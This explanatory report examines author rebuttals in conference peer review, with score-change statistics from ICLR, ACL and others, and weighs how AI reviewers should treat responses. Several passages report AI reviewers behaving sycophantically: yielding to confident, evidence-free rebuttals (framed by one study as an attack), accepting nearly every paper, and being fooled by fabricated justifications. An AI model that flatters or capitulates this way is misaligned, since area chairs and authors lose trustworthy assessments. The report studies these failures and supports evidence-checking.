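# What studies of author responses in peer review imply for AI reviewers and automated research checking

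## Author responses and AI reviewers: the background

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Reviewers describe a paper's strengths and faults and recommend for or against it. Before deciding whether to accept a paper, many venues let its authors answer the reviews in an author response, which computer scientists usually call a rebuttal. After reading it, a reviewer may raise, lower or keep the paper's score. Language models now write some of these reviews, and researchers disagree about how a model should respond when authors answer its criticism.

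Much of the evidence on human reviewers comes from one machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In computer science, conferences often take the place of journals. ICLR publishes its reviews, author responses and decisions, even for papers it rejects.

### One review cycle

For ICLR 2025, authors submitted their papers by 1 October 2024. Three to five reviewers, most often four, read each paper and had until 3 November to write their reviews. ICLR asked them for a summary, a list of strong and weak points, an initial recommendation with one or two key reasons, and questions for the authors. Reviewers also graded soundness, presentation and contribution, stated how confident they were, and gave an overall rating, which this report calls the "score" from here on.

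A review has one score but many objections, which are specific faults the reviewer claims to find. One of ICLR's own sample reviews contains eleven numbered questions for the authors about the experiments alone. Authors respond to objections, but most studies measure scores, so their data can miss a reviewer who concedes several points without changing the score.

On 13 November the reviews became visible to the authors and the public, and two weeks of open discussion began. Authors posted their responses and reviewers replied. By then each reviewer could also read the other reviews of the same paper, so it is hard to credit a later score change to the response alone. ICLR told reviewers to stay open to raising or lowering their ratings.

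The authors' part in the discussion ended on 26 November. Reviewers then talked for two more weeks with the area chair, who weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* required an online meeting for every borderline paper, one with an average score near the acceptance threshold. The organisers picked these papers mainly by their scores and by how far the reviewers differed, and expected three or four per chair. After the meeting, the reviewers made their final recommendations and explained what had or had not changed their minds. The area chair then wrote a meta-review, which ideally listed the reviewers' points and how the authors had dealt with each. Authors learned the outcome in January.

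The average score does not determine that outcome. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which runs another large AI conference, tells authors that senior committee members do not average the scores. They also consider the text of the reviews, the response and the discussion.

### What authors may put in a response

Sometimes the reviewer has misread the paper, and the authors point to the passage that answers the criticism. Sometimes the reviewer is right that an experiment is missing, and the authors run it. They may also rewrite the part that drew the criticism and upload a new manuscript, or they may disagree and argue that the reviewer's point is wrong or doesn't affect the paper's claims.

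Venues differ considerably in how much they let authors respond and revise during review. ICLR limits the length of each comment but not the number of comments, and authors may change the title, abstract and body of the paper during the discussion. Reviewers may request new experiments if these are limited in scope and check results already in the paper. Reviewers don't have to read every revision, and an area chair may disregard one that departs too far from the original submission.

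AAAI's rules for its 2026 conference were far stricter. Authors had 2,500 characters in total, roughly 400 words, to respond to all their reviews. They could explain why an experiment was unnecessary, but they could not include links or new results, even results a reviewer had requested, because reviewers cannot properly check rushed experiments. An AAAI response therefore consists almost entirely of argument, while an ICLR response can include new data, so a reviewer who never changes their mind would be easier to defend at AAAI than at ICLR.

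At a journal, an editor collects the reports and, unless the paper is rejected outright, usually asks for a revision. The authors return a changed manuscript with a letter that answers every comment, and often the same reviewers read both. This may go on for several rounds and many months. Journal reviewers therefore have a revised paper to judge, while conference reviewers often have only an explanation of the old one or a promise to fix it later. Some venues fall in between. Under the *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* of ACL Rolling Review, a shared service for computational linguistics conferences, reviewers update their assessment after an author response, and a rejected paper can also return to the same reviewers in a later cycle.

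### The ICLR scale

ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 chose from six scores: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compiled the scores from before and after the response period for those two years, and later comparisons rely heavily on its data. ICLR used the same six scores in 2022, and *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reproduces that year's labels for them.

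| Score | Label | Points to the next score up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong reject | 2 |
| 3 | Reject, not good enough | 2 |
| 5 | Marginally below the acceptance threshold | 1 |
| 6 | Marginally above the acceptance threshold | 2 |
| 8 | Accept, good paper | 2 |
| 10 | Strong accept, should be highlighted at the conference | – |

The steps between scores are uneven, and the one-point step from 5 to 6 matters most because it moves a reviewer from rejection to acceptance. A reviewer who goes from 6 to 8 adds two points but already favoured acceptance. On a paper with four reviewers, the first change raises the average by 0.25 and the second by 0.5, so an average gain doesn't show how many reviewers changed their minds, or by how much.

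The gaps in ICLR's scoring scale also hide small changes of opinion. A reviewer who gave a paper a 6 and likes it slightly more after the response, but not enough to give it an 8, has to leave the score at 6. A language model that scores in decimals can move from 6.0 to 6.4, which an experimenter will record as a change. Any comparison of how often humans and models change their scores has to allow for this difference.

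Review scores cluster around the acceptance threshold. Of the 13,021 reviews from 2022 in *What makes a successful rebuttal*, 57% gave a 5 or a 6. For 2026, ICLR moved to an even scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that if the conference accepted the papers with the highest average scores, up to its actual acceptance rate of 29%, a one-level change by a single randomly chosen reviewer would flip the decision on about 30% of submissions. Area chairs do not follow averages so mechanically, but the estimate shows why authors work so hard on their responses even though most reviewers do not change their scores.

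### AI reviewers in late 2026

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes a review or gives a score. The largest official trial took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, which reviewed papers from August to November 2025. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, without replacing any human reviewers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

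The system first examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate passes, using a code interpreter to check mathematics and a web search tool to find related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it. The review contained a synopsis, a summary, detailed strengths and weaknesses, and references, but no score or recommendation. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

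Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to its underlying model caught 43%.

In 5,834 voluntary survey responses, participants rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead in identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

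Authors could choose to respond to the AI review, but the response shared a 2,500-character limit with their answers to the human reviewers. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase saw the AI review only with the rejection, too late to respond. For the remaining papers, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the human reviewers could consider the authors' response, but the AI system would not update its review. The biggest deployment of AI reviewing to date therefore provides no evidence of how a model handles an author's response, because the organisers never gave the model one.

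Some research prototypes simulate the exchange between reviewers and authors. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists systems in which models play reviewer, author and decision maker in a dialogue. It also lists DIAGPaper, which tests each claimed weakness against a rebuttal before keeping it. Researchers have also begun to measure how AI reviewers behave when they receive a response.

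AAAI's choice to withhold scores looks prudent given an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Verma's team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the two strongest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Newer models have replaced all six, so the exact rates are dated, but a model can evidently list faults well and still misjudge how much they should count.

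### Undeclared use

Some human reviewers also use language models to write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 21% of them (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in such numbers, but when it ran the same detector on reviews from 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, it classed none as fully AI-generated. The reviewers it flagged did not necessarily break the rules, since ICLR permitted them to use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output.

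Firmer evidence of rule-breaking comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which in 2026 had one policy that banned language models in reviewing and another that allowed them. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 people who reviewed in exchange for having their own work considered broke rules they had explicitly accepted. The organisers rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions.

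A reviewer who had a model write the review may well give the author response to a model too. AI reviewers have probably already read some author responses, with no disclosure and no record of their instructions.

### Do AI reviews now match human ones?

In October 2026, King and Worthington, two researchers at Harvard, published *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which compared 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The drafts and human reviews came from a service that pays carefully chosen experts to review work before its authors send it to a journal. A model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judged which review of each paper was better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third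 of the human rate.

Nine days later, the computational biologist Heng Li disagreed in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). Li argues that models produce similar judgments, so one model's preference for another's review proves little, and that editors who have not studied a paper closely cannot tell how deep a review of it goes. Li's main concern is what happens after the review, when journal authors must answer every comment point by point. Li describes an AI-written review with more than thirty comments. According to Li, no study has yet tested AI reviews in a realistic cycle where authors have to answer them this way.

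The first objection is weaker than it looks, because King and Worthington anticipated it. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was rewarding style, and the human editors also preferred the AI reviews. Li's view that authors generally favour human reviews is also hard to reconcile with the AAAI survey, in which authors were more enthusiastic about the AI reviews than committee members were. But Li is right that AAAI's authors were free to ignore the AI review, and authors may like thirty suggestions more easily when they don't have to answer them. King and Worthington also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

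The AAAI results fit best with a middle position like that of the Stanford computer scientist James Zou, who says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is very good at spotting gaps but judgement calls still need people. Similarly, the most common complaint in the written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

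Both sides of this dispute are comparing first reviews. A system could write a better first review than a person and still handle the authors' answer worse. This is a particular worry because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to shift towards the other party's view regardless of the evidence. Training is probably part of the cause, since developers tune models on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right.

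## Three views of what an AI reviewer should do with an author's response

Few people have set out a full policy for how an AI reviewer should handle author responses. Most positions are implicit in how someone built a dataset, ran a conference or designed a tool. The three main proposals are that the model should revise its score as a human reviewer does, that it should review once and leave the response to people, or that it should treat the response as a set of claims to check and change its score only when a check succeeds.

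### Revising the score

Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Peer Review as A Multi-Turn and Long-Context Dialogue with Role-Based Interactions*, criticized earlier systems for reducing peer review to one step, generating a review from a paper. They argued that real peer review is iterative, so they proposed four steps. A model reads the paper and writes an initial review, the authors respond, the model writes a final review with a score, and a decision maker weighs the whole exchange. To let others train models for these roles, they collected 26,841 papers and their reviews from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*.

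*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, supports the same arrangement. Its authors had earlier defined automated reviewing as a one-turn process because language models then handled long conversations poorly. Now that models handle them better, the authors see a role for models in "evaluating the author responses, checking their revisions, and providing iterative feedback".

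*Re2* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest dataset of this kind, contains 53,818 author responses from 45 conferences and workshops. Zhang and colleagues also want models that understand a response and reply to it, but mainly for a practice reviewer that authors consult before submitting, so that fewer weak papers reach conferences. Giving in too easily does less harm in a practice reviewer, which misleads one team about its own paper, than in an official one, which can change who gets published. Zhang and colleagues still had reason to worry about it, since two small open models accepted every paper in their test until they were trained further. The researchers attributed this to a tendency to please.

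The best argument for revision is that AI reviewers make mistakes. In the AAAI trial, participants told Biswas and colleagues that the AI reviews had misread some equations and tables. A human reviewer's misreading affects one review, but a system that misreads a certain kind of table can repeat the mistake across thousands of papers in a day. Authors are the most likely to notice these errors because they know their own work best. If the system cannot take corrections, the errors stay in its assessments.

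This argument shows that an AI reviewer should be correctable, but not that it should learn when to concede by copying people. Tan and colleagues reward such copying when they measure how close a model's final score comes to the human one. In *Position*, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), who want AI assistance throughout peer review, ask conferences to record why each score changed and which sentence of a response resolved which concern. They argue that a model trained without such records can only imitate outcomes, not learn the reasoning behind them.

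### Reviewing once

AAAI took this approach at its 2026 conference. The AI review stayed fixed, while AAAI's instructions let human reviewers revise their reviews and ratings after reading the authors' response. AAAI did not directly explain this rule in its FAQ, but it did say that the AI review should be factual, that subjective judgements belonged to human reviewers, and that only humans were responsible for decisions. So the AI review was more like an expert's report to a committee than a committee member's vote.

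Part of the case for this arrangement is that it spares authors from feeling obliged to respond. AAAI made answering the AI review optional, but if the model could change its score, authors who knew that a good answer might raise it would feel obliged to write one. Li objects to compulsory point-by-point answers, though Li is less worried about AI reviews as optional second opinions. Li argues that peer review is also a social process in which the authors' feelings matter as much as the science. Li would go further than AAAI and let editors discard any review they strongly suspect a model wrote.

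The other part is that a second score may be hard to interpret. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI reviewers on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, using evidence-free responses, which confidently contradict the review but add no new data, argument or reference. The reviewers gave way to these responses, which the paper classes as an attack on the review process. If a model behaves like this, its revised score reflects both the paper's merit and its authors' assertiveness, and an area chair who sees only the score cannot separate the two.

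The authors may not have written the response themselves. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that helps authors draft one, and *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) describes another system, which answers a review point by point and merges the answers. To test its system, *Paper2Rebuttal* took ICLR records from Zhang and colleagues' dataset and sorted them by whether the paper's score or acceptance status had improved. The same records can therefore help models write more persuasive responses as well as judge them. Authors could also test responses on an AI reviewer in private as often as they liked, which they cannot do with a human committee.

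Leaving the response to people works only if people read it and act on it. According to Wei and colleagues, most ICLR reviewers between 2019 and 2025 stayed silent during the discussion with authors. If an AI reviewer claims a fault that isn't real, the objection could survive because nobody dealt with it. Some participants in the AAAI trial similarly worried that AI reviews might mislead the people making decisions.

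### Checking the claims

Suppose a reviewer objects that the authors never tuned the method they compare theirs with. The authors reply that an appendix describes the tuning, that their method's advantage holds over five more runs, and that this advantage matters in practice. A system built for checking would ignore how confident the authors sounded and handle each claim separately. It would look up the appendix, rerun the code if the authors had supplied it, and pass the claim about practical importance to a person.

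This rule draws on proposals from several groups. The general case comes from You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*. They want AI to act as an auditor that produces evidence people can inspect, and they oppose training it to predict human scores. They write about submitted papers, but their reasoning also applies to author responses.

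They describe the problem with a small model. Let T be a paper's true value and S its score. Reviewers verify a fraction q of the time, and otherwise rely on surface signals, which add an error Δ that is unrelated to T and averages zero. You and colleagues write the score as S = T + (1 − q)Δ, and the correlation between score and true value is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71 with no verification and 0.89 when q is one half.

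The formula slightly overstates the correlation because it treats every score as a blend of verified and unverified judgement. If reviewers verified half the papers fully and the rest not at all, the correlation would be 0.82. In both versions, verification brings scores closer to true value, and better-written reviews do so only if they also reduce the error. Checking a claim in an author's response raises q, but a persuasive response that nobody checks can add to Δ.

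You et al. give the example of a paper that reports a 0.5% gain on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A model that imitates reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and criticize its missing citations. An auditor would rerun the experiment with different random seeds and settings to see whether the gain persisted. *FactReview* (2026) presents a working system of this kind that compares a paper's claims with the literature and runs its code. Human reviewers who used it found more problems in less time, though they were examining papers, not author responses.

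You et al. also cite a warning from NeurIPS 2024, another large machine learning conference. An AI assistant there helped authors comply with a submission checklist, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications. This resembles an author response in that someone gives a model a written reason, and the model accepts it without checking whether it is true.

Some claims can't be settled by running a test and have to be judged by comparing arguments. A fresh judge may help with these. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then presented a conflicting answer. The models accepted the conflicting answer more readily when it came from a user in a later turn than when they saw both answers at once and had to choose. The same model gave the original answer and judged the side-by-side comparison, so a system might get some of the benefit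 without a second model. But these were exam-style questions with known answers, and a dispute over a paper's contribution often has no known answer.

Checking also raises a fairness problem. If a score can rise only when the authors' claim passes a check, a reviewer's unsupported objection stands by default, and authors must disprove something that nobody has shown to be true. The remedy is to check the objection as well. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated review process. A model acting as area chair compares the reviewers' claims with the paper and the literature, and discards those without support. The model playing the author must cite the literature or the review it is answering, and the AI reviewers may reply once. This puts the system somewhere between revision and checking. The paper reports results with and without a response for three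 types of AI reviewer, and all three matched ICLR's actual decisions less well with one, so requiring citations was not enough by itself to make the exchange helpful.

### Common ground

These positions overlap in leaving some judgement to people. Wei and colleagues want humans to remain the final judges, and You and colleagues want people to weigh the evidence an auditor produces. Wang and colleagues, whose results support the case for a single review, also recommend tying an AI reviewer's scores to explicit evidence and sending disputed judgements to people. Conferences also insist on human responsibility. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit a review to also report the assessment they wrote themselves.

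Supporters of a single review can still accept AI in the later stages. AAAI planned an AI summary of where the reviews agreed and differed, for senior committee members only. Li suggests that journals give human reviewers automatic AI feedback on their reports. Supporters could also accept a tool that told human reviewers whether a passage cited by an author existed, as long as the tool did not change a score.

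Supporters of revision and of checking both want the model to receive the response, because otherwise it cannot correct its errors. They disagree about what should happen when the authors make a plausible argument that the model cannot test. Supporters of revision would let the model change its assessment, while supporters of checking would keep the score unchanged until a person decides.

### Four questions that divide them

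Supporters of revision take human reviewers as their example, so their case depends heavily on whether human score changes track merit. In data compiled by Kargaran and colleagues, ICLR accepted a far larger share of the papers whose scores rose than of those whose scores stayed the same. But area chairs see the new scores when they decide, so this doesn't show that the scores rose for good reasons. Other evidence points to social influence. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), a study of a large computational linguistics conference, found that reviewers' score changes depended largely on the scores other reviewers gave the same paper, and that the text of the response added little to predictions of those changes.

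Records of score changes can be unreliable. *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* lacked some initial scores and used a language model to guess them from the response and the final score. If human reviewers turn out to raise scores mainly to agree with colleagues, whether or not the authors have dealt with the fault, a supporter of revision should stop using human behaviour as the target. They could still want a model that revises, but they would need another way to teach it when to do so.

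The case for a single review depends more on whether models give way more than people do. Showing that models yield to confident responses that offer no evidence isn't enough, because tired or polite human reviewers may do so too. A fair test would give people and models the same responses and the same scoring scale. It would also include a matched control that repeats the exchange without the challenge, to show how much the score would have changed anyway. If models changed their scores no more than people did after responses without evidence, and at least as much after sound ones, AAAI's rule would lose much of its justification. Li's objection would still stand, because it concerns what authors have to endure. If models instead conceded far more often than people on the same papers, that should persuade supporters of revision to keep a model's second score out of decisions.

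A model capitulates when it gives up a correct judgement under pressure, and corrects itself when it gives up a mistaken one after a challenge. A model that never changes its score does neither, so a low rate of score changes doesn't show that it reviews well. Kim and Khashabi therefore count separately how often a model accepts a challenge when its first answer was right and when it was wrong. A model that kept the first rate near zero and the second high, on real papers and in ordinary conversation, would weaken the case for a single review and make elaborate checking look unnecessary. The case for a single review would look stronger if every method that reduced capitulation reduced correction just as much.

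The case for having an AI reviewer check an author's response depends most on how much of the response a machine can check. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is most capable on structured tasks whose results can be confirmed externally, and much weaker on tasks that need scientific judgement. A page citation is easy to check, and a short proof or a rerun of supplied code often is too. But Kong and colleagues also note that code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that authors sometimes promise revisions they never make. A tool can't verify such a promise until the revised paper is available.

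The answer will also differ between venues. At ICLR a checking system could rerun the authors' new experiments, but AAAI bans new results and links, so there it could check little beyond quotations, references and derivations. If the points that decide scores are mostly about novelty and importance, a checking system will leave nearly everything that matters for people to judge, and in practice it will work much like AAAI's single review with a better search tool. Supporters of checking would then have to admit that it settles only the easy part of the dispute. If most of those points are factual, supporters of a single review would find it hard to explain why a machine that can test an author's correction should ignore it.

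## How often human reviewers change their scores

The share of scores that change after an author response ranges from 10% to almost 60% across studies, largely because researchers count different things. Some count reviews, some count papers, and a few estimate how many decisions the response changed. If one of a paper's four reviewers raises a score from 5 to 6, a quarter of the paper's reviews have changed and so has its average score, but the decision may well stay the same.

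### ICLR 2025

The largest of these datasets covers ICLR 2025. New scores overwrite old ones on the conference's website, so Kargaran and colleagues saved the scores when ICLR released the reviews and again after the response period. Among the 46,353 reviews they compared, the score rose in 10,728 (23%), fell in 640 (1%) and stayed the same in 34,985 (75%).

Reviewers who raised their scores went from 4.64 to 6.34 on average. This 1.7-point rise is about one step on the ICLR scale, where most neighbouring scores are two points apart. The most common increases were 5 to 6, 6 to 8, and 3 to 5, in that order, and each is a single step. The few reviewers who lowered their scores went from 5.95 to 4.10 on average.

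The average score rose for 5,807 of 11,431 papers (51%), fell for 377 (3%) and stayed the same for 5,247 (46%). The share of papers with a rise is higher than the 23% of reviews with one because a paper with four reviewers has four chances of a rise. If every paper had four reviewers and rises were spread at random over the reviews, about 65% of papers would have at least one, or 1 − (1 − 0.23)⁴. The actual share is lower because several reviewers of the same paper often raise their scores together. This pattern alone doesn't show whether they found the same response convincing or followed one another.

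ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Based on these rates and the number of papers in each group, papers whose average rose made up about 88% of all accepted papers.

ICLR used the same scale in earlier years, so the scale doesn't explain why more scores rose in 2025. In 2024, scores rose in 17% of reviews and for 42% of papers. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* reports 18% and 43% for 2022. Reviewers were also more active in 2025, posting in the discussion of 51% of reviews, compared with 40% in 2024.

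Adding reviewers can raise a paper's average score even if nobody changes their score. In 2022, ICLR added reviewers to 139 papers after releasing the first reviews, and the average rose for 73 of them.

### Other conferences

At the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers were about as likely to lower a score as to raise it. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* counted 245 increases, 248 decreases and 3,377 unchanged scores, so 13% of scores changed. At least one reviewer changed a score on 419 of 1,538 papers, or 27%. The average score was 3.17 both before and after author responses.

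Reviewers can change their scores a lot while the average stays almost the same. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,544 ICML papers chosen as likely borderline cases. Between the first reviews and the end of the discussion, the average score rose by only 0.01 on a six-point scale. But the standard deviation of scores, a measure of how far a paper's reviewers disagreed, fell from about 1.1 to 0.9. Reviewers' scores had moved closer together, with the increases and decreases cancelling out.

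*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) found that ICML's regular reviewers updated 43% of their reviews after an author response. This figure counts edits to the text of the review, which a reviewer can make without changing the score. The rate was 34% for reviewers who had volunteered, 47% for more senior reviewers, and 61% for a small group of novices whom the organisers had selected and mentored.

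One of the lowest rates comes from NeurIPS 2016 (then called NIPS). *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 1,193 of 12,154 reviews changed, or about 10%, across 886 of the 2,425 submissions. *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* (Yom-Tov, 2025) reports that 15% of reviews changed, mostly upwards. The 15% figure covers separate scores for novelty, quality and confidence.

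*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reports changes in 29.7% of 3,006 reviews at EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference that gets its reviews through ACL Rolling Review. This is the highest rate for individual reviews.

The chairs of CHI 2020, a large conference on human-computer interaction, reported in *The effect of rebuttals* that the average score changed for 59% of the 2,275 papers whose authors responded, but by half a point or more for only 8%.

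The table below compares these counts. Its last column shows the estimated effect on decisions and draws on *Rebutting Rebuttals*, an opinion article by Dershowitz and Verma in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. For ICLR, the column gives the share of submissions that dropped out of the top 30% because of score changes.

| Conference | Reviews whose score changed | Papers whose scores changed | Submissions whose outcome may have changed |
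|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 10% | 37% | – |
| ACL 2018 | 6% up, 6% down | 27% | 1% to 6.6% |
| CHI 2020 | – | 59% of papers with a response | 3.7% |
| ICML 2020 | – (43% changed the text) | – | – |
| ICLR 2022 | 18% up, 1% down | 43% up, 5% down | – |
| ICLR 2024 | 17% up, 1% down | 42% up, 4% down | just under 6%, by rank |
| ICLR 2025 | 23% up, 1% down | 51% up, 3% down | just under 6%, by rank |
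| TheWebConference 2025 | 15%, mostly up | – | – |
| EMNLP 2025 | 30%, direction not given | – | – |

The EMNLP figure needs the most care. Reviewers there could change their scores by half a point, and 24.2% of all reviews changed by that amount, while only 5.5% changed by more. On ICLR's scale, many of the reviewers who moved half a point would have had to leave their scores unchanged. The sample may also lean towards successful papers. Lu compares each submission's first draft with its camera-ready version, the final text that authors prepare after acceptance, so rejected papers appear to be missing. At ICLR, scores changed most often for accepted papers.

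The 29.7% also doesn't show how often reviewers conceded to authors, because it may include reviewers who lowered their scores, for example after reading a poor response. At ACL, half of the score changes were downward.

### Reviews that authors answered

Authors don't answer every review. At ICLR 2025 they posted in the discussion of 73% of them, so the 23% rate includes many reviewers who had nothing to respond to. Kargaran and colleagues give the authors' participation separately for reviews that rose, fell and stayed the same, and this makes it possible to work out the rate for answered reviews alone:

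- Answered reviews that rose: 95.65% of 10,728 ≈ 10,261
- All answered reviews: 73.05% of 46,353 ≈ 33,861
- Share of answered reviews that rose: 10,261 / 33,861 ≈ 30%

The same calculation for 2024 gives 4,656 out of 21,427, or 22%. For 2022, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* reports 3,089 unanswered reviews, 2.8% of which still had their scores raised. Excluding these reviews increases that year's rate from 18% to about 23%. These higher rates are the better benchmark for experiments in which every AI reviewer receives a response.

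In 2025, scores rose in about 4% of the reviews that authors left unanswered, compared with 30% of those they answered. This 26-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of responding, because authors choose which reviews to answer and have little reason to spend a week on a paper they expect to be rejected. At ACL 2018, papers without a response started with an average score of 2.4, well below the conference average of about 3.2.

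In *Rebutting Rebuttals*, Dershowitz and Verma compared score changes on ACL papers with and without an author response, grouping the papers by initial score. They found no significant difference within any group. Reviewers changed 8% of their scores even on papers whose authors had not responded. Dershowitz and Verma conclude that perhaps half of all changes have causes other than the response. Their comparison is fairly weak evidence that responses do nothing, since only 348 papers lacked a response and most of those had low scores, but it shows that counting how many scores changed after a response overstates the effect of responding.

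Counts of raised scores can also understate how persuasive responses are. At ICLR 2025, reviewers posted in the discussion for 87% of the reviews whose scores they raised, but only 39% of those whose scores they left unchanged. An unchanged score can therefore mean that the reviewer weighed the response and rejected it, or never came back. When reviewers did post, they raised about 40% of their scores. That rate probably overstates how persuasive responses are, because a reviewer who has decided to raise a score has a reason to announce it.

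*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* recommends requiring every reviewer to either change or confirm their score at the end of the discussion. Without this step, the data don't distinguish reviewers who stood by their scores from those who never revisited them, so a low rate of change is poor evidence that people resist bad arguments.

### The effect on rankings

A conference has a limited number of places, so a higher score helps a paper mainly by moving it above other papers. If every paper's average score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. ICLR's acceptance rates are consistent with this. Average scores rose by 0.28 during the 2024 response period and by 0.37 in 2025, but the conference accepted 31% of papers in the first year and 32% in the second.

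Score increases change rankings because they are uneven. In 2025, the papers whose average score rose went from 5.21 to 5.97, a gain of 0.76, while 46% of papers gained nothing. If one of a paper's four reviewers moves from 5 to 6, its average rises by only 0.25. That paper may overtake some whose scores did not rise, but it gains less than the typical paper that rose.

Kargaran and colleagues measured the combined effect by ranking all papers on their average score before and after the response period. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% dropped out of it. The top 30% is close to ICLR's acceptance rate, so roughly that share of likely acceptances became likely rejections. Over 40% of the papers in the top 5% dropped out of that group, compared with around 10% of those in the top half.

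Kargaran and colleagues infer from this pattern that responses may matter more at selective conferences. The contrast is much smaller when the numbers are given as shares of all submissions. Twenty per cent of the top 30% is 6% of submissions, 10% of the top half is 5%, and 40% of the top 5% is 2%. A selective conference accepts fewer papers, so the same number of exchanges makes up a larger share of them.

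At ICLR 2025, 6% of submissions, or a little under 700 papers, dropped out of the top 30%, and the same number took their places. These figures include all score changes during the period, whatever the cause.

### Borderline papers

A score increase is most likely to change the outcome for papers near the acceptance threshold. Many papers there have nearly the same average, so even a quarter of a point can move one past many others. A paper that starts at 3 can gain a full point and still be far from acceptance. At ICLR 2022, papers that started with an average below 5 rarely got in, and the cut-off after the response period was about 6.

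Few papers that started with low scores at CHI 2020 rose high enough to be safe from rejection. The highest-scoring rejected paper averaged 3.62, so every paper above that was accepted. After the response period, 169 accepted papers had moved from below 3.62 to above it, but only eight of them had started below 3.0.

Reviewers also mostly change scores near the threshold. At ACL 2018, most changes involved scores of 3 or 4 out of 6. At EMNLP, 65.6% of the half-point changes were between 2.5 and 3.0 or between 3.0 and 3.5. These changes occurred in about 16% of all reviews, and Lu notes that a shift in this range can move a paper from one level of recommendation to the next.

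Some of this concentration arises because more reviews start near the threshold than far from it. Dershowitz and Verma also found that authors were more likely to respond when their initial scores were in the middle of the range, which adds to the concentration. So the counts do not prove that a reviewer who gave a borderline score is much more open to persuasion than one who gave a low score.

*Paper Copilot* (2025) shows that the clearest score increases at ICLR 2025 were among papers selected as spotlights or for oral presentation, the conference's two highest categories. Scores for rejected and withdrawn papers barely moved. This pattern is still compatible with borderline papers having the most to gain when the response period begins, because ICLR assigned the categories after the scores had gone up, and some papers were selected partly because of the rise.

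### How many decisions change

Moving up a ranking isn't the same as getting in, so Dershowitz and Verma tried to count decisions directly. They called a response effective if it met six conditions:

- the authors had responded;
- the conference accepted the paper;
- the original reviewers' average rose by at least 0.1;
- none of these reviewers lowered a score;
- no late review came in above the average;
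- at least one reviewer raised a score so that it ended up further from the paper's initial average than before.

The last condition excludes reviewers who merely joined the majority. At ACL 2018, 100 accepted papers had both a response and a higher average score, and this condition alone removed most of them. Twenty-four papers met all six conditions. Eight or nine of those would probably have been accepted on their initial scores anyway, which leaves about 1% of the 1,545 submissions.

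This estimate is probably too low. Suppose three reviewers give a paper a 4, and a fourth gives it a 2 after misreading a table. The authors point out the mistake, and the fourth reviewer raises the score to 4. Conferences have a response period largely for cases like this, but Dershowitz and Verma's rule would exclude the change because the reviewer moved towards the average. Scores alone don't show whether a reviewer accepted a correction or gave in to colleagues.

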